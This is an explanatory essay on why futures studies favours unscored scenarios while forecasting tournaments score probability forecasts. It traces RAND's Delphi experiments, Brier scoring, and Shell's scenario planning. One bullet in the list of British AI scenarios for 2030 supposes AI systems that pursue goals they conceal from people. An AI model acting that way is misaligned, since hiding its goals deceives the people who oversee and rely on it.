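# Why futures studies rejected scored prediction and forecasting tournaments embraced it

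## What do futurists and tournament forecasters disagree about?

Futures studies is the profession and academic field that studies possible, probable and preferred futures. Its practitioners call themselves futurists, and their work for governments, firms and other organisations is usually called foresight. Futurists typically produce scenarios, which are stories of how the future might unfold, and rarely say what will happen. A scenario is usually one of a set and has no probability attached.

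Forecasting tournaments, by contrast, produce probability forecasts. Each forecast is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a defined event is to happen by a defined date. An organiser puts the same questions to many people, then scores their forecasts and ranks the forecasters once the outcomes are known.

Futurists and tournament forecasters have both studied what AI will be able to do by 2030, and the two pieces of work look almost nothing alike.

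### Five stories about 2030

In June 2026 the British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, an update of a set from 2023. For the first set, the office picked five factors that looked important and hard to predict, such as how capable AI becomes and how much nations cooperate. It gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Staff removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the update, the office split one factor in two, put each on a five-point scale and rewrote the scenarios with the help of expert workshops.

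The test that cut 32 down to 13 was plausibility, which many scenario planners use in place of probability: the story could happen and it hangs together. These are the five that the office now offers:

- *Slow Burn*: progress slows after 2028, and AI disrupts less than people expected.
- *Open Frontier*: progress slows here too, but capable systems spread widely, and so does malicious use.
- *Augmented Growth*: AI can do most of what a remote worker does, people stay in charge of most tasks, and the economy booms.
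- *Transformation Economy*: AI is about as capable as in *Augmented Growth*, but it displaces office workers in large numbers and most of the profits go abroad.
- *Take-Off*: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and some systems pursue goals that they conceal.

*Take-Off* comes closest to what AI researchers call transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more.

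The office wants officials to use the set for scenario planning, which means testing and improving plans against contrasting scenarios. Suppose a department that funds mathematics has a ten-year plan to train more mathematicians. In a workshop, the team would consider what each scenario would mean for its area. In *Slow Burn*, skilled people still supply most of the new ideas, so the plan may need little change. In *Take-Off*, decades of scientific breakthroughs arrive within a few years, and the team would have to explain what the training would then be for. The team might end up with a more flexible plan and a list of early signs to watch, but it would not know whether *Take-Off* has a 2% chance or a 40% chance, because the office put likelihoods outside the scope of the work and states that the scenarios are "not predictions".

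Many scenario sets are simpler than this one. SF Encyclopedia's *Futures Studies* describes a common method of choosing two uncertain variables, giving each two states, and writing one story for each of the four combinations. Not all futurists do scenario planning. Dator's *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009) distinguishes the University of Hawaii's use of "alternative futures" from it.

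### A number for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting, runs a monthly survey of experts on AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Alongside them the institute surveys members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, people whom organisers chose for a top record in scored forecasting tournaments. (The panel is a survey and not a contest, but it borrows the tournament's kind of question.)

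In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous mathematics problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. The median expert forecast in *Wave 2* (2025) was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2030, with the top quarter giving 50% or more and the bottom quarter 10% or less.

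Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also co-wrote the panel's first paper, gave 2%, 40% and 80%. Much of the reasoning he gives in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, concerns definitions. "Substantially help" means that five specialists would agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably out of reach without the AI. "Solve" means that the Clay institute accepts the solution. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), that cannot happen until two years after a suitable journal publishes the solution, and mathematicians must also generally accept it. A yes by the end of 2027 therefore required publication by the end of 2025, which is why Mayland put the first number close to zero.

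A proof came early, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement historic and defends the "unhurried" pace of the prize process, so the forecasting question stays open. If a journal publishes the proof by the end of 2028, the question could still resolve yes by 2030, but the timing would be tight. The only prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came seven years after publication.

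Forecasters call a question resolved when its outcome is known and they can score the forecasts on it. This can take a long time. In one large tournament on existential risk, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The example also shows a weakness in the 20% median. Some panelists gave low probabilities because they doubted that current AI could do creative mathematics, and others because of the two-year rule. The first group has turned out wrong about the mathematics, and the second may still be right about the timing, but the median combines their forecasts. Readers can distinguish the two groups only through the panelists' written reasons, which the institute also collects.

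### How the scoring works

The usual score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by issuing whichever forecast would score best, whatever they thought of the weather. He proposed a score that forecasters could not expect to improve this way.

Call the forecast p, and call the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

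(p − o)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always saying 0.5 costs 0.25 every time, so anyone who averages worse than 0.25 would have done better to say "fifty-fifty" throughout. (Brier's own version adds the squared error for the event to the squared error for its absence. It runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at exactly double.)

Why can't a forecaster game this? Suppose she believes that the probability is q and reports p. She expects to pay (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, and the sum rearranges to

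q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, which reflects how uncertain the event looks to her. The second term penalizes her for reporting a probability other than the one she believes, and it is zero only when her report, q, equals her belief, p. If she believes 0.7 and reports 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.21. If she reports 0.9 to look decisive, it rises to 0.25, the same as if she had reported 0.5.

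A score with this property is a proper scoring rule: its best expected value comes from reporting the probability that one actually believes. Squaring matters here. If the organiser charged the plain gap between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect to pay 0.42 for an honest 0.7 and only 0.30 for a false claim of certainty, and she would learn to exaggerate. (Properness concerns the expected score. Someone who cares only about finishing first among hundreds of rivals still has some reason to gamble on extreme numbers.)

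Mayland's 40% forecast on the 2030 question will receive a penalty of 0.36 if the answer is yes and 0.16 if it is no. The panel's 20% forecast will receive a penalty of 0.64 if the answer is yes and 0.04 if it is no.

Neither result would show that the person's probability was wrong. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, and a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. A long record can show calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A short record can mislead, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% ten times has about a 15% chance of seeing five or fewer of the ten events happen. Over a hundred such forecasts, the chance of seeing fifty or fewer is below one in ten thousand.

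Brier published an early check of this kind, using 85 forecasts of rain. When forecasters had put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is consistent with their forecasts. When they had put it at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Rain was more common when they had given it a higher chance, but they were far too sure of rain when they thought it likely.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, as Brier also pointed out. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The best scores go to forecasters who can correctly move their probabilities towards 0 and 1.

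### What is actually in dispute

The futures side includes the World Futures Studies Federation, the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies and its long-time head Jim Dator, and government foresight teams such as Britain's. The tournament side includes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project identified the first superforecasters, the company Good Judgment Inc, the Forecasting Research Institute, and public platforms such as Metaculus.

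Neither side thinks the future is fixed. Dator, in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, holds that "the future" cannot be predicted, because it does not exist, but that "alternative futures" can and should be forecast. Dator also rejects the idea that anyone's guess is as good as anyone else's. Tournament forecasters give probabilities because they are uncertain, so a forecast of 40% does not state whether the event will happen.

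Some of the disagreement is about words. When Dator talks of forecasting an alternative future, he means working out in detail one of several ways things could go, whereas tournament forecasters use "forecasting" to mean assigning a probability to one event.

Once differences in terminology are settled, two disagreements remain: whether a statement about the future should include a number, and whether someone should later check it against what happened and record the score.

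*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes scenario planners as believing there are too many possible futures to judge more than their plausibility, while forecasters think they can calculate odds. The Government Office for Science sides with the planners, arguing that uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved with more data or calculated probabilities. Futurists also object that some predictions are self-altering, meaning they change what people do and so change whether they come true. For example, a convincing warning of an epidemic may get enough people vaccinated to prevent it. Forecasters can partly answer this objection with a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if some other event or policy occurs, such as the chance of an epidemic if vaccination stays at last year's level.

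Futurists and tournament forecasters differ less over numbers than their slogans suggest. Futurists have long used Delphi, in which organisers survey experts anonymously over several rounds and share the group's answers between rounds. The answers are often numerical. Dator, interviewed in SOIF's *The prediction business*, calls four broad images of the future (continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation) "equally likely", which is a probability judgement, though an odd one. The British scenarios include the finding that by 2030 AI systems will "likely" work with more autonomy than now. This is also a forecast, but a tournament organiser would want a numerical probability and a definition of more autonomy.

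The two sides disagree more about checking their work against events. In the Government Office for Science's scenarios *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, AI in 2030 is still poor at producing novel insights. The Riemann hypothesis was proved five months after the office published the scenarios, and the proof fits poorly with both. A tournament forecaster who had put a high probability on that limit would now expect a worse score. The office gave its scenarios no probabilities, so they can't be scored this way, and it would answer that it wrote them to improve plans. Its evidence that they do is that departments across government use the scenarios and keep requesting them, which shows demand but not better plans.

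## Did both traditions begin at RAND?

Futures studies got its best-known method, Delphi, from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of a US Air Force collaboration with the Douglas Aircraft Company just after the Second World War. Tournament forecasters took their usual scoring rule from weather forecasting. But RAND staff also scored forecasts against outcomes, and until the early 1970s some of the same people worked on both Delphi and scored forecasting.

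RAND's interest in foresight came from the atomic bomb. Military experience seemed a poor guide to nuclear war, and statisticians had little past data to extrapolate from. According to the sociologist Christian Dayé's *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (2020), when officials asked experts for a way to foresee the future, they proposed consulting experts, and hardly anyone at the time noticed that this was circular.

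### Early tests, and the first Delphi

One way out of the circle is to check whether the experts are any good. Olaf Helmer, a logician in RAND's Mathematics Division (listed in RAND's catalogue as Helmer-Hirschberg), suggested this early on. *An Experiment in Estimation* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1947) proposed measuring how reliably the available staff could predict, along with two further experiments on whether group size and extra information made a difference.

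Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick followed in 1948 with a study of short-term predictions, which they published in 1950 as *The Prediction of Social and Technological Events*. Another in-house project combined the published forecasts of horse-racing experts, which anyone could check within a day. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Norman Dalkey, one of Helmer's colleagues, reported that people who made precise and definite predictions in RAND's early studies tended to do better. People with higher scores on a general achievement test also did slightly better. Both advantages nearly vanished once the researchers combined individual predictions into a group prediction.

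The answers to these early questions soon became known, but the answer to the question in the first Delphi study did not. Dayé dates that study to 1951, though Dalkey gave 1953. Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After several rounds of questionnaires, the highest estimate was about twice the lowest.

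Nobody ever learned the right number, so the main result to report was that the estimates converged, which shows agreement rather than accuracy. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. The phrase treats reliability and consensus as one goal, but Dalkey's own later experiments showed that the two could diverge.

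### Why trust an expert who cannot explain?

Helmer also wanted a philosophical justification for relying on experts. He, Dalkey and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had all studied with leading logical empiricists, a school that modelled knowledge on logic and the exact sciences. Carl Hempel, a member of the school, held that explanation and prediction share a structure. An astronomer explains an eclipse by deriving it from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, and predicts one by doing the same derivation in advance.

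Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, argued that explanation and prediction must meet the same standard in the exact sciences but not in the inexact ones, among which they counted engineering, medicine and most of social science. General statements in these fields have exceptions, so nobody can strictly derive an event from them. An explanation must still leave little doubt about why the event happened, but a prediction only needs grounds for thinking one outcome more credible than its rivals. A doctor who has seen hundreds of similar patients, for example, may have good reason to predict a relapse without knowing the mechanism that would explain it. Helmer and Rescher concluded that the inexact sciences need tools designed for prediction, including the systematic use of expert judgement.

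They proposed to judge an expert by how often he or she had given the highest probability to the hypothesis that turned out to be true. They also wanted to check the expert's calibration, which they called accuracy. By this argument, an organisation that relies on experts ought to keep a record of their scores.

The same paper recommended simulation and gaming, which RAND's Social Science Division had already taken up. From 1954 the division ran political games in which teams of experts played governments in a crisis and reacted to each other's moves. The players explored how a situation might develop without firmly predicting how it would. Scenario planning resembles these games more than it resembles the early Delphi.

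### Fifty years ahead

Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, and Helmer made Delphi famous with *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They asked six panels about the next ten to fifty years in science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked at RAND or consulted for it. The outsiders included Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French writer who became a leading figure in European futures studies.

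In the science panel, for example, members spent the first of four rounds listing breakthroughs that they thought the world needed and could achieve within fifty years, and Gordon and Helmer condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second round, each member spread probabilities over a series of time periods for every item. Gordon and Helmer used these to find the year by which each member gave the item an even chance, then took the median of those years. In the last two rounds, they told members what the panel as a whole thought, asked those who disagreed for their reasons, and reworded items that had caused confusion.

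The panel's median forecast for when drugs to change personality would be widely used moved from 2050 in the second round to 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Gordon and Helmer could not tell how much of this shift came from argument, because the question's wording and some of the panelists had also changed. Across the whole study, the range containing the middle half of the answers to a repeated question typically narrowed to about five-eighths of its original width.

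Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were forecasting in the sense of "mapping out possible futures", as opposed to predicting a single one, and any futurist today could say the same. They claimed no reliability for the results. Yet they also hoped to narrow down dates, and they assembled the panels' medians into descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000 that read like predictions. The historian Jenny Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, describes them as offering a general theory of prediction. In the report, Gordon and Helmer hoped only that experts, pressed for their reasons, might supply the beginnings of such a theory.

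Since each date marked an even chance, a well-calibrated panel would have seen about half of its events happen by their dates. The panels correctly expected a worldwide system of communications satellites by 1984. They also expected a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by then, but none of these happened. The automation panel's median date for a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150 was 1990, with the middle half of answers between 1984 and 2000, but no machine had done so by 2000. The population panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, well below what past growth suggested, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion.

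RAND's retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), lists successes such as artificial organs and oral contraception, and failures such as the population figures. It gives no count or score, so it does not show how well the panels did, although the original study had the dates and probabilities needed to check their calibration. Bauman also attributes the idea of controlling gravity to one panelist, but the science panel as a whole gave it an even chance by about the middle of the twenty-first century, and Gordon and Helmer were surprised that the panel had not rejected it outright.

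Gordon and Helmer also had an answer to the problem of self-altering predictions, which one of their panelists had raised. Let f(x) be the probability of an event if the forecaster publicly announces the probability x. If announcements change nothing, f is flat. If they are self-fulfilling, f rises with x, and if they provoke people into preventing the event, it falls. As long as f has no jumps, there is always at least one value for which

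f(x₀) = x₀

and a forecaster who announces x₀ will be announcing the truth. Suppose that an epidemic has a 60% chance if the public hears that there is no risk, and that every extra percentage point in the announcement cuts the chance by half a point. Then f(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x, and an announcement of 40% produces a risk of exactly 40%. The catch is that the forecaster has to know how people will react, which may be harder to forecast than the epidemic.

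### Does Delphi make groups more accurate?

Dalkey guessed that by 1969 well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, under way or planned. In 1968 his team had tested whether the method worked, using students mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions about almanac facts, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students had to estimate the answers, which the researchers could look up.

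Part of the benefit of asking a group is arithmetic, because the median answer is always at least as close to the truth as half the group's answers. If the true number is above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further from the truth than the median is, and the reverse holds if the true number is below it.

Discussion added little to this. In one experiment, two teams of five answered some questions by talking and others by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 of 20 questions. Dalkey acknowledged that this could easily be luck, and he based his conclusion on several experiments that tended to favor questionnaires.

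Feedback between rounds helped modestly. Students saw the group's median and the range of the middle half of answers, then answered again. Across 220 questions, the median moved closer to the truth on 89, moved away on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements.

A group's answers can improve even when its members learn nothing except what the others said. Dalkey found that the students who stuck to their first answers had usually been nearer the truth than those who changed. For example, if the truth is 100, the people who stick average 110, and an equal number who change average 200, the whole group averages 155. If those who change all move to 155, the group's average falls to about 133. This accounted for part of the gain. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth also changed their answers more, so some of them apparently knew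 more than they had used the first time.

But the answers moved toward the median much more than toward the truth. Their spread shrank far more than their error, and Dalkey judged that the groups had converged too much. In a small test of another feature of Delphi, students whose answers fell outside the middle range wrote down their reasons and the researchers circulated a summary, but accuracy did not improve. Gordon and Helmer had relied on this exchange of reasons when they defended Delphi against the charge that it simply averages away unusual opinions.

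### Forecasts that came due

Almanac questions already have answers, so the researchers next tested predictions. In May 1969, 151 UCLA students in eight groups answered 40 forecasting questions, 20 to a group, about events up to about six months ahead (Dalkey and Brown, 1971, *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*). The students estimated how many planes hijackers would take to Cuba that summer, how many votes Georges Pompidou would win in the French presidential election, and how long the first American on the Moon would spend on its surface. Eight questions were never resolved because the answer was too complicated to obtain or the wording matched nothing in the published statistics, and organisers of forecasting tournaments still face both problems.

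The error measure was the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between the group's median and the true answer, so guessing half the right number counted as equally bad as guessing twice the right number. The groups were typically within 3% on the price of the British pound in October, but typically wrong by a factor of about five on the length of the Moon walk, which lasted 135 minutes. When feedback changed a group's median, the new median was more accurate 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a set of almanac questions.

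Disagreement in the first round turned out to be a useful warning. The correlation between the spread of a group's answers and its error was 0.63 for the forecasts and 0.39 for the almanac questions. The second round then removed much of this warning. On 29 of the 32 resolved questions, the error grew relative to the spread. A client who saw only the final answers would have seen experts in close agreement and had no way to tell how much of it the procedure had produced. (These "experts" were students, and none of the forecasts ran for decades, so the result transfers to the 1964 study only with caution.)

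Thomas Brown, also at RAND, came closest to a modern tournament. In *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems* (1970), he examined what he called reproducing scoring systems, now known as proper scoring rules. He had doubts about using them for political, economic and military forecasts, because forecasters might not try to maximise their expected score, they might have a conflict of interest, and it might take a great many forecasts to tell the accurate forecasters from the others.

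In July 1970 he tried it anyway, with 31 summer students at UCLA aged 18 to 41. They forecast economic, political and military quantities for that December by assigning probabilities to the possible values, and almost all of them managed it. Brown (1973), in *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, scored the answers once the true values were known. The students were overconfident, as the true values fell too often in the tails of their distributions, the ranges they had thought unlikely.

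Averaging the forecasts helped correct the students' overconfidence, and the best method he tried combined their probability densities. If one person is sure that a number lies between 10 and 20 and another is sure that it lies between 30 and 40, the average gives each range a 50% chance, so the combined forecast is less confident than either person's.

Only four of the 31 outscored the consensus: two seniors, in history and economics, and two graduate students, in counselor education and opera. They may have been early superforecasters, but a single set of questions can't separate skill from luck, as Brown's warning about the number of forecasts implies. Giving the same four a new set of questions would test whether they could outscore the consensus again.

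### From accuracy to consensus

In 1974 RAND published an attack on its own method, Harold Sackman's *Delphi Assessment*. The report examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards, including the American Psychological Association's, for questionnaires and experiments on people (Sackman, 1974). Sackman complained of vague questions, snap judgements on complicated issues and inconsistent rules for choosing experts, whose answers often looked the same as laypeople's. He considered the consensus that organisers reported to be "manipulated group suggestion", and argued that nobody could trust the forecasts while the questions had no link to an independent check on the truth. He wanted governments and companies to drop conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it.

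Sackman was partly unfair, because Dalkey had compared Delphi answers with the truth hundreds of times, and the method had given a small gain for students making short-range estimates. But Sackman was right about what clients were buying, which was expert opinion on the distant future. The student experiments could not show that such opinion was reliable, and their findings on excessive convergence support his complaint about group suggestion. He also conceded that he had not surveyed the full range of applications and had not proved his suggestion that most Delphi results were unreliable.

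Delphi's users could respond by scoring their forecasts or by no longer presenting Delphi as a way to predict accurately. Sackman had conceded that it might be useful as an informal exercise for exploring a problem. Murray Turoff had moved toward this kind of use by 1970 with the "policy Delphi", which collects differing views on an issue from a panel.

The purpose had been shifting for some time, and Dayé traces the change through what RAND's researchers expected of their experts. He uses "prediction" for a claim that rests on the authority of the person making it, and "forecast" for one that rests on evidence a specialist has weighed. The first Delphi called for forecasts in this sense, and Helmer and Rescher set out to justify them. In Dayé's judgement, the 1964 study went back to predictions; Gordon and Helmer admitted that they should have pressed harder for reasons. A client who can't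 check an answer for decades and has few reasons to examine has little besides the experts' agreement to judge it by.

The rules of the Delphi procedure also encouraged agreement. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes inviting only people whose answers fall outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, from around 2023, gives the method's goal as exploring whether experts agree, and notes that researchers often treat that agreement as a form of evidence.

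In *The Future of the World*, Andersson finds a wider split among the people who studied the future in these decades. Some wanted a closed science of limited probabilities, and others saw the future as open. RAND had taken both approaches, sometimes within one report.

Meteorologists, who can check their forecasts against events every day, still routinely used scored probability forecasts. Helmer and Gordon took their work to the Institute for the Future, one of the new futurist organisations. The institute's archive lists reports by both of them and by Richard Rochberg, who had worked on Dalkey's experiments, on subjects including technology assessment and the future of State of the Union reports. According to Andersson's *The Future Factory* (2019), futures research left the established social sciences in the 1980s and 1990s for risk studies, artificial intelligence and neuroscience, and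 found a fast-growing market for paid advice.

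## How did futures studies come to reject prediction?

Ossip Flechtheim, the political scientist who coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s, wanted forecasts and thought universities should teach about the future. Raskin (1977) quotes him recalling that the aim was to establish "a degree of credibility and probability of forecast". In *Futurology*, Flechtheim (1972) still called the subject a new science and held that systematic forecasting would be valuable even if it revealed only the inevitable.

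Andersson, by contrast, describes Flechtheim's futurology as a systematic kind of utopian thinking that did not aim at prediction. Both readings have some merit. Flechtheim wanted societies to make rational decisions about the long term, but he complained that forecasters merely extended the destructive trends of the present, such as the arms race, and never asked whether anyone wanted them. His *Futurologie* (1968) opens with two encyclopedia entries on futurology. The West German entry calls it a critical analysis of future issues, and the East German entry calls it an attempt by bourgeois scientists to predict how capitalism will develop. Flechtheim hoped to free thinking about the future from the control of both sides.

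At first, researchers could speak of futures in the plural and still put numbers on them. Seefried's history of the field, *Shaping Tomorrow's World*, quotes Olaf Helmer of RAND writing in 1967 of "a multitude of possible futures, with associated probabilities". Helmer thought researchers could estimate these probabilities and, to some extent, change them.

### Possible futures, at Ford's expense

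The best-known argument against a science of the future came from the French political writer Bertrand de Jouvenel, who developed it with American funding. In the 1950s the Ford Foundation was supporting European social science as a defence against Marxism. It worked closely with the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an organisation of anti-communist intellectuals whose links to the CIA became public in 1967. At one of the Congress's seminars, apparently in 1956, de Jouvenel met a Ford officer, Waldemar Nielsen, and they planned a project on the future of democracy, in which eminent thinkers would write essays on countries including France, Britain, Yugoslavia and India. De Jouvenel called the essays *futuribles*, a play on the French for "possible futures".

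Ford wanted a liberal alternative to the long-term planning that poorer countries were adopting under Marxist influence. De Jouvenel became more interested in what anyone can know about the future. In *The Art of Conjecture*, published in French in 1964, he argued that the future contains no facts, because reliable facts come only from the past. People who think about the future can therefore only conjecture, and he put "art" in the title to avoid "science". Their job is to find the developments that the present could lead to, so that people can choose among them. Ford's staff complained that he had strayed from the assignment, and the foundation let the grant lapse in 1967.

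De Jouvenel's book became something close to a bible for futurists, many of whom knew nothing of his American connections. But he still considered likelihood. According to Seefried, he distinguished possible, probable and wished-for futures. Futurists still define their field with a version of that trio, and they kept the word "probable" long after most of them had stopped saying "prediction".

The physicist Dennis Gabor supplied the slogan for the rejection of prediction in *Inventing the Future* (1963), where he wrote that the future cannot be predicted but futures can be invented. Many people have since repeated the line as their own. Don Norman objects in *You can't predict the future by inventing it* that inventing things does not help with prediction, because not even the inventor can foresee how a successful invention will change the world decades later.

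### Who owns the future?

Many European futurists saw Herman Kahn as a villain. He was a former RAND physicist famous for *On Thermonuclear War*, a dispassionate study of how countries might fight and survive a nuclear war. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener, his colleague at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*. The subtitle described the book as only a framework for speculation, and they presented several alternative worlds alongside a "surprise-free" one in which existing trends continued. But they also listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century, which later researchers could score.

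Robert Jungk, a journalist and refugee from Nazism, had been attacking this kind of work for years. In his 1952 book, published in English as *Tomorrow Is Already Here*, he described RAND's giant computer as the symbol of a civilisation that had handed its decisions to machines. In the mid-1960s he went to a conference on prediction at Yale that Helmer and Theodore Gordon also attended. Jungk told his newspaper that the forecasters were the cowboys of a new Wild West. He thought they were trying to manipulate events to fit their science and might bring about the world conflict they kept predicting.

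Critics often targeted Delphi because its users had asked experts how probable a nuclear war was, but not whether it was desirable. In a 1955 book, the Dutch futurist Fred Polak gave the critics a theory of why that mattered. He argued that societies move towards their images of the future, and that Western societies had lost their hopeful ones. If he was right, even an honest gloomy forecast could do harm, because it would help to form the image that people then acted on.

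Jungk and the peace activist James Wellesley-Wesley started the organisation Mankind 2000 at a disarmament conference in London in 1964. Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace research, helped them build it, and in 1969 he and Jungk edited a book of the same name. The book includes a manifesto for freeing the future from the forecasters, which declares that "the future belongs to all of us, not to small oligarchic groups or interests." According to the manifesto, governments, armed forces and large corporations commissioned at least four fifths of the work in the field. It adds that poorer countries seem to accept that their future is to catch up with the rich countries' present, which lets the rich countries define the future for everybody.

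The manifesto makes a different complaint from de Jouvenel's, warning that powerful groups could end up as the only ones with a good understanding of what is coming. Its signatories worried that forecasting worked, at least well enough to give an advantage to whoever paid for it, so a forecast coming true would not have answered Jungk's objection. Their remedy was to make research on the future international and democratic. Jungk contributed the future workshop, in which people who would have to live with a decision, such as the residents of a neighbourhood or the staff of a hospital, discussed what they feared and what they wanted instead.

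### An "s" in Bucharest

The critics got a permanent organisation at a conference in Bucharest in 1972. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government sponsored the conference and kept the participants under surveillance. Jim Dator and Eleonora Masini, who both later led the organisation, told Andersson that the atmosphere was frightening. They also remembered that the futurists wanted to use the plural "futures", which implied that history could go in more than one direction, and that a Communist Party official objected that this contradicted party doctrine.

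The evidence for the quarrel comes from interviews conducted decades later. Pavel Apostol, the Romanian philosopher who handled the drafting of the charter, wrote an account of the disputes in January 1974 but left this one out. He had already been in prison once, so he had reason to be discreet. The Soviet futurist Igor Bestuzhev-Lada apparently faced threats of prison when he got home from Bucharest.

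The World Futures Studies Federation adopted its statutes at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in 1973, with de Jouvenel as its first president. Its founders agreed to accept differing views of the future, including those of what the radicals called "establishment futurology", and hardliners such as the American strategist Zbigniew Brzezinski took part. But the RAND group never joined. It had its own base at the Institute for the Future, whose circle had taken editorial control of the journal *Futures* in 1970. From then on, people with experience of checking forecasts mostly belonged to different organisations from those who ran the federation.

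The federation fell short of the hopes set out in the manifesto. In 1980 its members included 152 Europeans, 71 North Americans, 30 Africans and 30 Asians. UNESCO twice refused it a higher status on the grounds that it did not represent the world well enough. In 1973 the federation's scientific committee turned down an invitation to meet in Tanzania because it doubted that an African country could organise the conference.

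Seefried describes a broader change of mood in the 1970s, after *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome, made the environment a central concern. Many futurists lost some confidence in technological forecasting and turned to scenarios and to exercises in which ordinary people imagined their own futures. During the same decade, their international networks came to accept the name "futures studies", partly because it could include the knowledge of people who were not scientists.

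Most of this account of the politics rests on Andersson's archival work, which futurists take seriously. Miller (2022), in *Jenny Andersson, The Future of the World*, calls her book a significant contribution to the intellectual history of futures studies. The publisher's summary of the book lists "Cold War warriors, nuclear scientists, journalists, and peace activists" among the people involved, so it is not surprising that they disagreed about what could be known.

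### Shell before the oil shock

Shell came to distrust forecasts for commercial reasons, and it learned the alternative from Kahn. In 1965 the company introduced a computerised system called Unified Planning Machinery, which planned everything from the oil well to the filling station six years ahead. Its designers assumed, without quite noticing, that the future would resemble the present.

Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a study of Shell's scenario archives, describes an experiment that began in 1967. Two of the company's planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. The exercise produced two main pictures of the world up to 2000. In the first, which Shell's planners renamed the "Belle Epoque", free trade and growth continued. In the second, the "world of internal contradictions", protectionism and government control spread,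 and the big oil companies declined as the coal companies had before them.

Wack (1985) describes in *Scenarios* what Shell did next. As an economist at Shell's French company, he first made four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would open its oil market or keep it closed. Many scenario planners still work this way, but Wack found these scenarios useless for making decisions. They put numbers on uncertainties that everyone already knew about and left managers with several simplistic strategies that contradicted each other. A set of four worldwide scenarios in 1971 failed for the same reason.

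Wack decided that the managers needed to know which parts of the future were already settled. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the river will flood at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days after that, and at Benares another two days later. These floods can be foreseen because the rain has already fallen. Wack called such events "predetermined elements" and everything else "uncertainties."

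Demand was the oil market's equivalent of the rain. American, European and Japanese imports were growing faster than ever, and there would soon be almost no spare production capacity. The planners then asked how each producing country would see its own interests. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground.

In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In the A scenarios, oil supplies were disrupted in 1975, when the oil companies were due to renegotiate an important price agreement. In the B scenarios there was enough oil, and their main purpose was to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect business as usual. One of them, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge oil discoveries everywhere, oil-producing countries that were happy to exhaust their reserves,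 and no wars or accidents to interrupt supply.

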